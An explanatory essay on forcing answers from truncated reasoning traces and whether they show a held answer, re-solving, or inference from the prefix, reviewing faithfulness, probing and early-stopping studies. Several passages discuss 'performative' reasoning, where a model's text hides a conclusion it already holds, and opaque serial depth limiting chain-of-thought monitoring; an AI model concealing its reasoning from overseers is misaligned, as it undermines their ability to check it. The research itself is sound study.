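# Forced answers in reasoning models: reporting a held answer or solving the question again

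## What a forced answer is and what it might be measuring

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software running it picks one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the answer given after the trace is complete is the final answer. According to *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026), this behaviour began as a prompting technique. Asking a capable model for intermediate steps improved its results on multi-step problems, and developers later built the behaviour into training.

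In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe reasoning traces as non-linear, with backtracking and self-correction. The 1,260 traces they annotated automatically averaged about 197 steps each. With so much text between question and answer, researchers want to know how early the model has its answer. A common method is to interrupt the trace and make the model answer at once. Researchers take this forced answer as what the model "believes" at that point. It may be, but the model may also have worked it out only because it was asked.

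### The procedure and its notation

A model might be given this arithmetic question: "Maya buys 7 boxes of pens with 12 pens in each, and gives 15 pens away. How many does she have left?" It might write this trace: "Seven boxes of 12 pens make 84 pens. She gives away 15. 84 − 15 = 69. Let me check: 69 + 15 = 84, so that is right." It then answers 69.

To get a forced answer, the experimenter lets the model finish, saves the trace, and discards everything after a chosen point, say the end of the first sentence. The remaining text is the prefix, in this case "Seven boxes of 12 pens make 84 pens." The experimenter then adds a forcing suffix, typically the marker that ends the reasoning section followed by a few words such as "The answer is". The model continues from there and gives a number, since the suffix leaves it little else to write. Repeating this after every sentence yields a series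 of answers, such as 69, 69, 69, 69 or 84, 84, 69, 69.

Studies force answers in different ways. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning after each sentence and add a suffix. For multiple-choice questions, the suffix opens a formatted answer field, so that the next token should be an option letter, and they record the most probable option. For numerical questions, it opens the box where the model must put its result, and they keep only questions whose correct answer is a single token. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) request an answer of up to 32 tokens every 64 tokens along a saved trace. The forced answers never go back into the trace, so the requests cannot affect the reasoning.

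With multiple-choice questions, an experimenter can measure the probability the model gives each option as well as see which letter wins. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) convert the model's raw scores for the four letters into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Because the four probabilities always add up to one, even a model with no leaning would produce a distribution, and in practice usually a favourite. Boppana and colleagues also had a second language model read each prefix and guess the answer. That model could return "N/A" when the text did not settle the question, an option that a forced answer does not allow.

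Some notation saves words. Let x be the question, r the trace, r_t the prefix up to point t, s the forcing suffix and y a possible answer. The forced-answer distribution is

p_t(y) = p(y | x, r_t, s)

that is, the probability that the model answers y given the question, the prefix and the suffix. At t = 0 the prefix is empty, and p_0(y) = p(y | x, s) is the no-reasoning baseline.

A different distribution describes what happens without the interruption. If the experimenter lets the model finish its reasoning many times from the same prefix and counts the final answers, the counts estimate the continuation distribution,

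q_t(y) = Σ_c p(c | x, r_t) · p(y | x, r_t, c)

where c runs over all the ways in which the model might complete the trace. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define the quantity in this form and estimate it by sampling continuations.

The continuation distribution q_t averages over the endings the model would write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. The forced-answer distribution p_t replaces them with an immediate stop, which the model would seldom produce in the middle of a trace. So p_t and q_t can differ without either being wrong. After "Seven boxes of 12 pens make 84 pens", q_t might put nearly all its probability on 69, while p_t still puts a good deal on 84, the last number in the trace so far.

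### Early answering in 2023

The method goes back to a test that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) named early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They asked whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process behind the answer. Their main subject was a 175-billion-parameter dialogue assistant, tuned on human feedback, which reasoned because the prompt opened its reply with "Let's think step by step". None of the models they used was a reasoning model in today's sense.

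Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, ranging from school science to algebra word problems. The chains averaged four sentences. The team truncated each chain after every sentence, and also before the first, which left an empty chain. They replaced the original chain with each truncated version, asked the model in a new turn for the single most likely answer, and recorded how often that answer matched the one given after the complete chain.

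To compare tasks, they plotted how often the answers matched against the share of the chain they kept, and measured the area above the curve. A task scores 0 if every prefix gives the same answer as the full chain. AQuA, the algebra task, scored 0.44. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from the Chinese civil service examination, scored 0.26, and ARC Easy, the easier of two school science sets, scored 0.02. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three lowest-scoring tasks, compared with more than 60% on AQuA.

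Lanham and colleagues inferred from a flat curve that the reasoning was post-hoc, "produced after the conclusion was already inevitable". They cautioned that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that they had no separate view of the model's internal reasoning against which to check any of their tests.

The same model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right both with and without a chain of thought. A model that can answer nearly every question without reasoning will give the same answer at nearly any cut, and this alone is enough to push the score towards zero. The outcome was "inevitable" in the sense that more sentences were not going to change it, but the truncation test does not show that the model had reached its conclusion by the time it wrote the first sentence. The results by model size fit this narrower reading. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters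 changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues had predicted something of the kind, because a larger model may be able to answer confidently without its chain.

Later users of the test have sometimes turned the inference into a scoring rule. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) asks a model for its answer without reasoning, then assigns 0, "unfaithful", if that answer matches the reasoned one and 1 if it differs. One limitation the paper lists, which is close to the central problem, is that asking only for an answer may trigger different processing from asking for reasoning.

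### Three ways to arrive at the same number

If the forced answer after "Seven boxes of 12 pens make 84 pens" is 69, we can't tell from the number alone where it came from.

The forced answer may be a held answer, meaning that the model's internal state already favoured 69 when the sentence ended and the suffix only brought it out. If so, the wording of the suffix should matter little, and a probe, a small classifier that reads an answer from the model's internal activations, should be able to find 69 before the suffix arrives. A model left to continue without the suffix should also mostly go on to answer 69, so p_t and q_t should agree.

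The model may instead be solving the question again. The question is still in the context, and 7 × 12 − 15 may be easy enough to solve with the computation the suffix allows. If so, the prefix contributes nothing, and p_t should stay close to p_0 throughout the trace. It should also stay the same if the experimenter replaces the prefix with unrelated text or a wrong sum. Accuracy should match what the model achieves without reasoning, however long the trace gets.

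The forced answer may instead be an inference from the trace. The prefix supplies 84 and the question supplies the 15 pens given away, but the model does the subtraction only after it is interrupted. If so, p_t should differ from p_0 on questions that are too hard to answer without reasoning, and should improve as the trace accumulates useful steps. Errors in the prefix should also carry over, so changing 84 to 82 should change the answer to 67. A probe applied before the suffix should find little sign of the answer, and another model of similar ability might do just as well given the same question and prefix.

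These predictions overlap. A model may form its held answer as soon as it has read the question, and that answer will match p_0 just as a re-solved one would. Editing earlier steps of the trace may change a held answer that depends on them, just as it would change an inferred one. There is also no reason to expect one account to fit every question, or even every point in one trace.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models after each step of a chain. Among the trials that eventually reached the right answer, fewer than 5% had it after one step, and accuracy rose with each further step. Re-solving cannot explain this rise, since the question was there from the start. But the rise is consistent with both of the other accounts. The models may have been updating a held answer as they wrote, or they may have had more to work with each time they were stopped.

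Changing the wording of the request tests more directly whether the model has a settled answer to report. Mo and colleagues put two differently worded suffixes after the same prefixes, so the model's state at the cut was identical. The two suffixes produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. They were right almost equally often across all positions, so neither wording was simply worse. Mo and colleagues conclude that an early request forces an answer out of reasoning that has not converged. That seems right if it means the model has no firmly held answer yet, but the model could still lean slightly towards one, because a change of wording would also override a slight leaning. The agreement late in the trace is harder to interpret, because by then the text has often nearly stated the answer, and any reader could infer it.

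### Belief claims and token savings

How much this matters depends on what the forced answer is for. Boppana and colleagues want to know whether a model's text keeps up with its internal state. They call reasoning performative when the model is already strongly confident of its final answer but keeps generating text that does not reveal this. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test mostly of recall, forced answers and probes both predicted the final answer early, well before the second model could predict it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and generally improved together.

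If forced answers succeed early on MMLU-Redux because the model already holds the answer, the text lags behind the model's state, and anyone who monitors the model by reading its traces has reason to worry. If they succeed because the model solves the question again, it didn't need the trace for those questions, but it may not have reached any conclusion for the text to omit. If the model infers the answer from the prefix, the trace contributed to the answer, which is nearly the opposite of performance. Boppana and colleagues acknowledge that a forced answer comes after a few extra passes through the network, in which the model can gather information from the earlier text, so their argument also relies on the probes.

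The claim in the title of Datta and colleagues' paper is more open to doubt. They report that, on average across their datasets, the forced answer of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model, changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. They interpret this as a gap between decision and explanation. But re-solving would also produce an answer that stays the same from the empty prefix onwards. The breakdown by task fits re-solving too. Before any smoothing of the data, the answer never changed in 97.7% of the examples that required choosing a software tool, but in only 19.4% of the numerical ones. This pattern could mean that the model decides early, or that it can often answer without reasoning.

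The origin of a forced answer matters less to someone who only wants to stop the model early and save tokens, because a correct answer is equally useful whether the model already held it or solved the question again when forced. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) keeps the first part of the trace, inserts a signal to stop thinking, and measures whether the answer is still correct and how many tokens the cut saved. Datta and colleagues likewise trained a probe to predict when further reasoning would no longer change the forced answer. This saved about 500 tokens per query on Qwen3-4B with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy, a result that holds under either account.

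The origin of a forced answer matters again, though, once a stopping rule relies on it. One popular rule stops the model when several forced answers in a row agree, on the assumption that a model that keeps giving the same answer has finished working on the question. On one mathematics problem, Mo and colleagues found that a model gave the wrong answer, 37, at ten consecutive requests but reached the correct answer, 46, when left to run. Across 3,420 traces, a rule that required twelve agreeing answers saved 32% of the tokens, but 216 of its stops, about one in nine, returned an answer that the model abandoned later in the full trace. In 155 of those cases, the model would have corrected a mistake if it had continued, and in 16 it would have lost a right answer.

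## What the model computes after the interruption

Almost every model in these experiments is a transformer, and this architecture limits where a forced answer can come from. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network transforms the result. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the final layer's hidden state at the last position.

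Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The hidden states at "84" in the pens trace therefore depend only on the text up to that point, so the software can compute them once and store what later positions will need.

### Fixed states and new positions

If the experimenter cuts the trace after "Seven boxes of 12 pens make 84 pens." and adds the forcing suffix, the suffix cannot change the hidden states at any position in the question or the prefix. Rerunning a saved trace from the start produces the same states. The model does all its new computation at the positions of the suffix and the answer, where it can use both the question and the prefix.

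Attention in each layer can read only the states that the layer below produced. If the model first computes 69 in layer 20, at the end of the prefix, the suffix positions can use that result only from layer 21 upwards.

Every forced answer involves some new computation. If the model already held 69, the suffix positions must still retrieve it from the stored states and convert it into a token. If it did not, they must also compute the answer, with or without help from the prefix. Computation after the interruption is therefore weak evidence that the model solved the question again. The two cases differ in what the suffix positions started from and how much they added.

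### Why a longer suffix adds little depth

Information can reach a later position only by moving up a layer. A model with L layers can therefore carry out at most L layers' worth of sequential steps on text it is given. A ten-token suffix adds ten positions that the model can process in parallel, but any sequence of steps that runs through all ten must still fit within L layers.

A sampled token is different because the model produces it at the top of the stack and feeds it back in at the bottom, so the next position can start from the result of a complete pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a difference between width, which extra context provides, and depth, which only generated tokens provide. The first answer token comes after at most L layers of new sequential work and the k-th after at most kL, although only the sampled tokens carry information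 from the top of the stack back to the bottom. An answer format with room for several sentences therefore allows reasoning that a single option letter does not. The model also sampled every token in the prefix, so the prefix contains the same kind of depth, and inference from the trace can therefore reach answers that re-solving from the question cannot.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on the limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step, such as a token. They count elementary operations, with a sum over n numbers taking about log₂ n steps because the additions can run in parallel pairs. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, their upper bound is

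4370 + 8 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the context. By this formula, adding a 100-token suffix to 1,000 tokens of question and trace raises the bound by about one step, from roughly 4,450.

Some other architectures have recurrent blocks, which pass information from one position to the next without going up a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that serial depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so even a fixed suffix adds some. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) found no open-weight model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and little growth over recent years, but it lists Kimi K3 among the models with unusually high depth per layer. It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a much less monitorable chain of thought than its predecessors. The cause is unclear, though the public evidence is consistent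 with a deeper architecture. People outside the companies that build closed models cannot say with confidence how much sequential work those models can do between two tokens.

### How much a model can solve in one pass

He and colleagues use the depth limit to define a task's ceiling, the best accuracy any procedure of fixed depth can reach. Their main test case is to find the combined result of a series of rotations from a set of 60, the group A₅. The order of the rotations matters, and no known shortcut avoids applying them in turn. He and colleagues rely on an earlier result in circuit complexity to put the ceiling for long series at 1 in 60, the accuracy of guessing.

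The experimenters trained small transformers on the task from scratch. Models that wrote down the running result after each rotation were right every time, for series of up to 128 rotations. When the experimenters replaced this chain of results with text that carried none of its content, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is chance level. Models that never wrote a chain could still track about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight.

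Large pretrained models did much worse than these figures suggest. Given the task in words, Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3% without a trace, even for four rotations. The largest scored 62% at that length with its full trace. The models failed because they had not learned to do this kind of task without a trace, not because they lacked depth. A two-layer model trained for the task can handle twice as many rotations, and the Qwen3 models did just as badly on two easier groups for which a fixed-depth procedure can in principle be perfect.

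*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports a similar gap for planning. Language models discovered deeper multi-step strategies within a single forward pass than earlier work had suggested, but they fell well short of small models trained on a graded curriculum, which had planned almost perfectly over at least 15 steps in one pass.

So the theory can rule out re-solving on long, strictly sequential tasks, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular model can answer a particular exam question in one pass, which has to be measured. He and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and on AIME, a harder American competition. They removed the content of the finished trace and forced an answer. On MATH-500 the models still got between 13% and 33% right, with the largest, Qwen3-32B, doing best. Their accuracy was 52 to 60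 percentage points lower than with the full trace. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 one, to zero on both.

For this model, a correct forced answer partway through an AIME trace almost certainly depends at least partly on the trace. On MATH-500, the model could have re-solved about one problem in three, so a correct forced answer early in a trace is much weaker evidence that the trace contributed.

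He et al. also forced answers from partial traces on the 2024 AIME. Given 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace, Qwen3-32B was right 13%, 33% and 60% of the time. The correct answer already appeared in the retained text for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems, so many of the model's early correct answers may just repeat a number it had already written. However, these are overall rates, and the problems it got right may not be the ones whose answers were in the text. AIME answers are also whole numbers below 1,000, so a small one can appear in a trace by chance.

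He and colleagues prove that the answer is one shallow pass away from the finished chain. From this theorem they draw the stronger conclusion that wherever accuracy survives truncation, the answer was already readable in the prefix. But they call an answer "readable" if a fixed-depth computation can obtain it from the question and the prefix together, and subtracting 15 from 84 is such a computation. The theorem therefore applies equally to a model that held 69 and to one that worked it out when forced to answer.

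These floors come from models of up to 32 billion parameters, and newer systems may be able to do more without written reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, still did substantially better with written reasoning than without it in competition mathematics, science and programming. But Astra also resolved elementary steps internally and wrote out only the crucial ones. Researchers who force answers from such a model therefore cannot reuse an older model's no-reasoning baseline, and a short gap in the trace may hide several steps that the model can readily redo.

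### Answers stored while the model read the question

If the model can answer a question in one pass after the interruption, it could also have answered it while reading the prompt. The pens question ends with "How many does she have left?", and the hidden states at those words can draw on all three numbers, so the model may have computed 69 there. The hidden states at the suffix, several sentences later, could then retrieve the stored result through attention.

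This would be hard to classify as either holding the answer or re-solving the question. The number was in the model's states before the suffix was added, but the model derived it from the question without using the trace.

The no-reasoning baseline cannot show whether the model reports a held answer or solves the question again. The model's states at the question are the same whether the trace after them is real, scrambled or missing, so anything stored there is available in every condition. How early the model can store an answer depends on the question's wording, because the model must first read enough to identify what is being asked.

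The model may also store an answer that it is not likely to give. For example, the states at the question might encode a first guess of 84 that the model would abandon as soon as it reasoned. A number encoded at one position may have no influence on what the model does next, so it is not necessarily a held answer.

Evidence on how far ahead models store their conclusions is mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites work by Esakkiraja and colleagues in which probes found decisions in a model's activations before it had generated any text. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) probed hidden states across a range of tasks and found a "myopic horizon", meaning that the states contained information about only a short way ahead. Both findings could be right if models store the answers to easy questions early and work out the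 rest as they generate text.

### What attention patterns show

The suffix positions may draw on both the question and the trace. Basu and Chakraborty measured how much attention each receives in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 15 grade-school mathematics problems. At the final answer token, 29% of the attention went to the trace and 71% to the question.

Attention weights measure how much one position reads from another, but a position can read a lot of text without using its content. The weights alone can't establish that the answer came mostly from the question, as it first appeared. Basu and Chakraborty therefore shuffled the sentences of the trace and compared how far attention to the trace dropped in the original and shuffled orders. They took a difference of at least 7 percentage points as a sign that the model was processing the content of its reasoning.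 They ran this comparison on three other small models, with 50 examples for each of five tasks.

| Model | Difference between real and shuffled traces, across five tasks |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7 billion parameters | 3 to 19 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 to 15 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 to 6 points |

The comparison is a sensible control, but it does not support all of Basu and Chakraborty's conclusions. They attribute the 29% largely to position, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model was not among the three they tested with shuffled traces. The 7-billion-parameter distillation, its closest relative in the table, met their threshold for content on the same mathematics set. Qwen3-0.6B showed no difference on that set, yet removing a single reasoning sentence changed its answer 55% of the time. This measure can evidently miss a model's dependence on the content of its trace.

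They also looked at when the answer emerges inside the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The logit lens converts a hidden state from a middle layer directly into a token prediction, as if it were the final layer's state. The most probable token stopped changing at layer 7 of 28, while the similarity between the states at the trace and the state at the answer peaked at layer 26. Basu and Chakraborty infer that the model had determined its answer before information from the trace arrived, but this doesn't follow, because the answer position can attend to the trace from the first layer. By layer 7, the model could easily have read a result already stated in the trace. Similarity between two states is also a poor guide to when information passed from one to the other.

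### What gradients and masks show

Gradients measure sensitivity instead of reading. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask how much the model's loss on its answer would change if they nudged the vector of each input token slightly. For token t they compute

g_t = ‖∂ℒ_A / ∂e_t‖

where ℒ_A is the loss on the answer and e_t is the token's input vector. Adding up g_t over the trace and dividing by the total gives the trace's share of the sensitivity. The prompt's share works the same way.

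To check the measure, they added hints to the prompts for graduate-level science questions and kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in its trace in 89.4% of these cases, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation did so in 54.3%. The gradient shares matched this ordering, with Qwen3-8B depending more on its trace and less on its prompt. This supports the measure only weakly, because a useless measure would put two models in the right order half the time.

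Another of their measures, the one closest to comparing p_t with p_0, ranked the models in the wrong order. They blocked the answer's attention to the trace and calculated how far the answer distribution moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged hints more often, showed the smaller shift. One possible reason is that the hint stays in the prompt, so a model can reach the hinted answer with or without its trace. Whatever the reason, the size of a shift away from the no-reasoning answer does not reliably indicate how much a model used its reasoning.

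Training can change how much a model's answer depends on the prompt relative to the trace. Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. As training went on, changing the hint's value in the prompt came to affect the answer more than changing it in the trace. This shift did not occur when they let only the trace positions contribute to the model's updates. A measurement of this balance in one model is therefore weak evidence about another model with a different training history, even if the architectures are identical.

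Jia and colleagues call their measures diagnostics and not definitive causal tests, with good reason. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which may differ from the effect of removing a sentence. It also reflects every route to the answer, including those from the prompt through the hidden states of the trace, so the prompt's share doesn't cleanly measure how much the answer bypasses the reasoning. Masking the answer's attention to the prompt has a related problem, because the trace positions remain and their states already contain information from the prompt. An answer that stays the same under masking may have come from the words of the trace or from an unwritten conclusion stored at the same positions.

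### The end-of-thinking marker

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ThinkLess* that a model compresses its reasoning into the marker that ends the reasoning section. In attention maps of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, early layers attended broadly to the trace, while deeper layers attended increasingly to the markers at its boundaries. They also inserted the end marker every 16 tokens in the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter distillation and compared the marker's top-layer hidden states. Neighbouring states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Li and colleagues concluded that each extra stretch of reasoning added little.

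The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. The top-layer state at the end marker is mainly used to predict the next token, and answers begin in much the same way wherever the reasoning stops. So two such states could be nearly identical and still lead to different numbers a few words later.

ThinkLess, the method built on this idea, inserts the end marker immediately after the start marker, so there is no trace to compress. Li and colleagues argue that the marker acts as a "semantic anchor" for reasoning that the model has internalised, citing the correct answers that the model still gives. But those answers are no-reasoning baselines, which a model can get right by solving the question in one pass, so they are not evidence that the marker summarises a trace when there is one.

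In a forced answer, the marker is part of the suffix, so any summary the model forms there comes after the interruption and cannot be evidence that the model held the answer beforehand. The marker might still be where the model gathers information from a trace, as it is usually the first new position after the prefix.

### What patching could separate

Activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another, comes closer to a causal test. Suppose an experimenter runs the pens question twice, and Maya gives away 15 pens in one version and 20 in the other. The prefix "Seven boxes of 12 pens make 84 pens." is the same in both runs, but its hidden states may differ because the questions before it differ. The experimenter copies the prefix states from the 20-pen run into the 15-pen run, adds the suffix, and forces an answer.

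If the model still answers 69, nothing stored at the prefix beyond its words seems to have affected the answer. If it answers 64, the prefix states carried something that the text did not. This could be a conclusion the model had already reached, or just the number 20, left over from reading the question, with the subtraction still to be done at the suffix. To tell which, the experimenter would have to find out what the copied states contain as well as whether they change the answer.

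## How the answer format leaves room for new reasoning

Because every token a model writes adds serial depth, the answer format limits how much new reasoning a forced answer can contain.

Reading an option letter from the next-token probabilities leaves the least room for new steps, but the options can help the model find an answer it hasn't worked out. Suppose the pens question offers 12, 69, 84 and 99. A model that has calculated 84 so far can rule out 84 and 99, because Maya gives some pens away, and 12 looks far too small. It can pick 69 without doing the subtraction.

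If the experimenter instead opens a box for the result, the model must write the number itself. A number takes only a few tokens, so there is room for working only if the token limit is generous. Mo and colleagues allowed 32 tokens, which is enough for "84 − 15 = 69". In a free reply, the experimenter ends the reasoning section and the model can write any text before its answer.

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how answer format affects a model's responses to the same questions. They rewrote numerical-answer questions from two broad multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, both as open questions and as yes/no checks of a proposed answer. Qwen3-32B answered every version with its thinking mode off, but it could still write text before the answer. A judge model found at least one explicit inference step in 37% of the yes/no responses, 87% of the multiple-choice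 ones and 90% of the open ones. Accuracy was 79%, 78% and 53%, respectively. Some of the drop on open questions comes from having no options to guess from. Even so, a correct forced letter is poor evidence that the model could have produced the value itself.

### Four forced answers in agreement

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, compared an answer box with a free reply after the same text. Vitenko ended the reasoning at every paragraph break in a trace by Qwen3-1.7B, opened an answer box and recorded the answer. An answer counted as settled once four in a row agreed, which happened after a median of about 540 tokens. The model then continued from that point in several ways, twice per question, on 387 questions.

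| After the fourth agreeing answer | Correct | Difference from thinking on, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vitenko returns the settled answer | 39.5% | −13.7 (−17.8 to −9.6) |
| The model stops thinking and writes an answer | 49.4% | −3.9 (−7.3 to −0.5) |
| The model thinks on normally | 53.2% | reference |
| The model thinks on, steered towards fewer checks | 53.0% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.7) |

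For the steered runs, Vitenko added a fixed vector to the model's hidden states at paragraph breaks, which made the model less likely to start doubting its work. This cut the remaining thinking from 2,388 tokens to 588.

Vitenko concludes that reasoning after a settled answer often still corrects it. The 13.7-point loss overstates this effect, though, because the runs that kept reasoning also ended with a freely written answer. In a like-for-like comparison, the runs that wrote an answer straight away scored only 3.9 points lower. The model recovered roughly ten of the lost points without further thinking in the reasoning section.

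If the settled answer had been the model's held answer, ending the reasoning and having it reply should mostly have produced the same answer. Instead, accuracy rose ten points, so at least one reply in ten replaced a wrong settled answer with the right one. But on questions where the settled answer was wrong, answering immediately still scored 7.1 points lower than continuing to reason.

Agreement among four forced answers is also weaker evidence of a held answer than it seems. The answers come from neighbouring points in one trace, so the model gets the same question, nearly the same text and the same small amount of computation each time. A model that solves the question again by multiplying 7 by 12, and leaves out the 15 pens, will answer 84 all four times.

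Vitenko chose questions that were hard for this model. Nearly all came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but Vitenko balanced them across four levels of difficulty, including problems the model had failed in all four earlier attempts. The model gets 90% of the full GSM8K test right, so the gap there would probably be smaller.

### Whether the box explains the gap

Vitenko does not report the length or content of the written answers, so we can only infer that the model reasoned in them. The ten-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the intervals for the settled and written answers do not overlap. Vitenko gives no interval for the difference itself.

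Formatting errors are a more serious alternative explanation. A model might have the right value but add a unit that the grader rejects, or copy the last number in the text when suddenly given an answer box. Requiring four agreeing answers screens out one-off errors, but not errors the model repeats every time.

*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for stopping reasoning early and reports results for answers given in an opened box and in a free answer section. The results for complete traces give a rough measure of how much the box lowers accuracy, because no reasoning was cut. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation scored 88.7% with the box and 90.6% without it. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 93.4% with the box and 93.5% without it.

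The box lowered scores more on MATH-500, where many answers are expressions and not numbers. The distillation scored 77.4% with the box and 91.8% without it. GPT-OSS-20B scored 92.3% and 95.1%. Its free answers averaged only seven tokens, too few for any real working, so the difference of almost three points probably comes from the format or the grading. But Vitenko's questions resemble GSM8K, where the box lowered scores by at most two points, which is evidence against formatting as the main cause of the ten-point gap.

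Lei and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy in a different setting. When they told models to answer directly without reasoning, only about 0.1% of the responses to yes/no questions contained explicit inference. They then started the response themselves with "The answer is" and an open box. Across the four models they tested this way, mean accuracy on the yes/no questions was 9 points lower than with the instruction. Responses to the instruction already contained almost no visible reasoning, so the format itself must account for most of the drop. Some responses left the box empty or unclosed, and the scoring counted only the first box.

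New reasoning still seems the more likely explanation for most of Vitenko's gap. In Vitenko's runs, as in those by Ehab and colleagues, the box came after several hundred tokens of working, whereas Lei and colleagues used no trace. But an abrupt box may disrupt a 1.7-billion-parameter model more than a larger one, and nobody has measured that effect separately. An experimenter could measure it by letting the model write the answer in a plain sentence, with no working, after the same prefixes.

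The answer format also affects what researchers conclude about individual reasoning steps. Vitenko forced answers before and after 43,539 points at which the model began to doubt its work. The forced answer went from wrong to right in 1.8% of cases and stayed wrong in 55.6%. If those answers left as little room for new reasoning as the settled ones, some of the checks that appeared to fail may have come at points where the model could already have written the right answer, given more room.

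### Reasoning in the answer section

Ehab and colleagues open the box to prevent models from continuing to think in the answer section. They also tested the models without opening the box. Their method decides after each paragraph whether to stop, and a length penalty controls how early it stops. The table gives results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at the highest penalty they used for each model. DRPO-7B is a version of the DeepSeek-R1 distillation that other researchers had trained to reason briefly.

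| Model | Mean trace before the stop, free-answer runs | Correct with a box | Correct with a free answer | Mean length of the free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7 billion parameters | 3,601 tokens | 33.0% | 44.2% | 5,220 tokens |
| DRPO-7B | 1,295 tokens | 30.5% | 42.1% | 2,058 tokens |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,148 tokens | 29.4% | 31.9% | 182 tokens |

When the distilled model's reasoning was stopped early, after about 3,600 tokens, it wrote an "answer" averaging 5,220 tokens, longer than the reasoning it was supposed to conclude. With a complete trace, its free answers on these problems averaged 366 tokens and were right 46.4% of the time. So after an early stop, the model resumed its reasoning outside the reasoning section and recovered nearly all of its accuracy. Anyone who recorded only the final number would miss this extra reasoning and conclude that the model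 already had the answer when it was stopped.

GPT-OSS-20B gained only 2.5 points from the free answer and remained far below the 65.4% it reached with complete traces. Ehab and colleagues report that it consistently gives only a final answer when told to, which they attribute to better instruction tuning. "Consistently" is a little strong for these AIME runs. The average free answer grew from 6 tokens after a complete trace to 182 after the earliest stops, so at least some replies must have contained more than an answer.

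Room for more reasoning does not always improve the score. On GSM8K, at the same high penalty, the distillation scored 87.8% with the box and 85.0% with a free answer, the reverse of the result for complete traces. Ehab and colleagues do not explain this. The model may start the problem again in its free reply and sometimes lose a correct answer that it would have put in the box. A free reply therefore does not always show more clearly what answer the model held at the cut.

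A trace may not reach the answer even when the model ends it by itself. Ehab and colleagues describe a problem about multiplying polynomials in which the distilled model recalled in its trace how to expand the product and match the terms, but worked out the result only in its answer section. In such cases, a forced answer can differ from the final one even after the trace is complete, because the model has not yet solved the problem.

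### Models told not to think

A forcing suffix that closes the reasoning section relies on the model using the rest of its output only to answer. Lei and colleagues tested this assumption without partial traces. They gave six models yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions and checked the visible text for explicit inference. They first ran each model with its thinking mode off or at its lowest setting, then added an instruction to answer directly without reasoning. They also tried the opened box with four of the models.

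| Question type | Responses with visible inference, thinking off | With the added instruction | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy with an opened box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5% | 0.1% | 84% | 75% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% | 78% | 60% |
| Open | 99.7% | 62% | 84% | 33% |

The accuracy columns cover only the four models that answered in the box. The open questions came from GSM8K and MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 is drawn. Lei and colleagues call this persistence "thinking inertia". Their judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with human annotators on 98.8% of 600 sampled responses, so automated judging is unlikely to explain the high rates.

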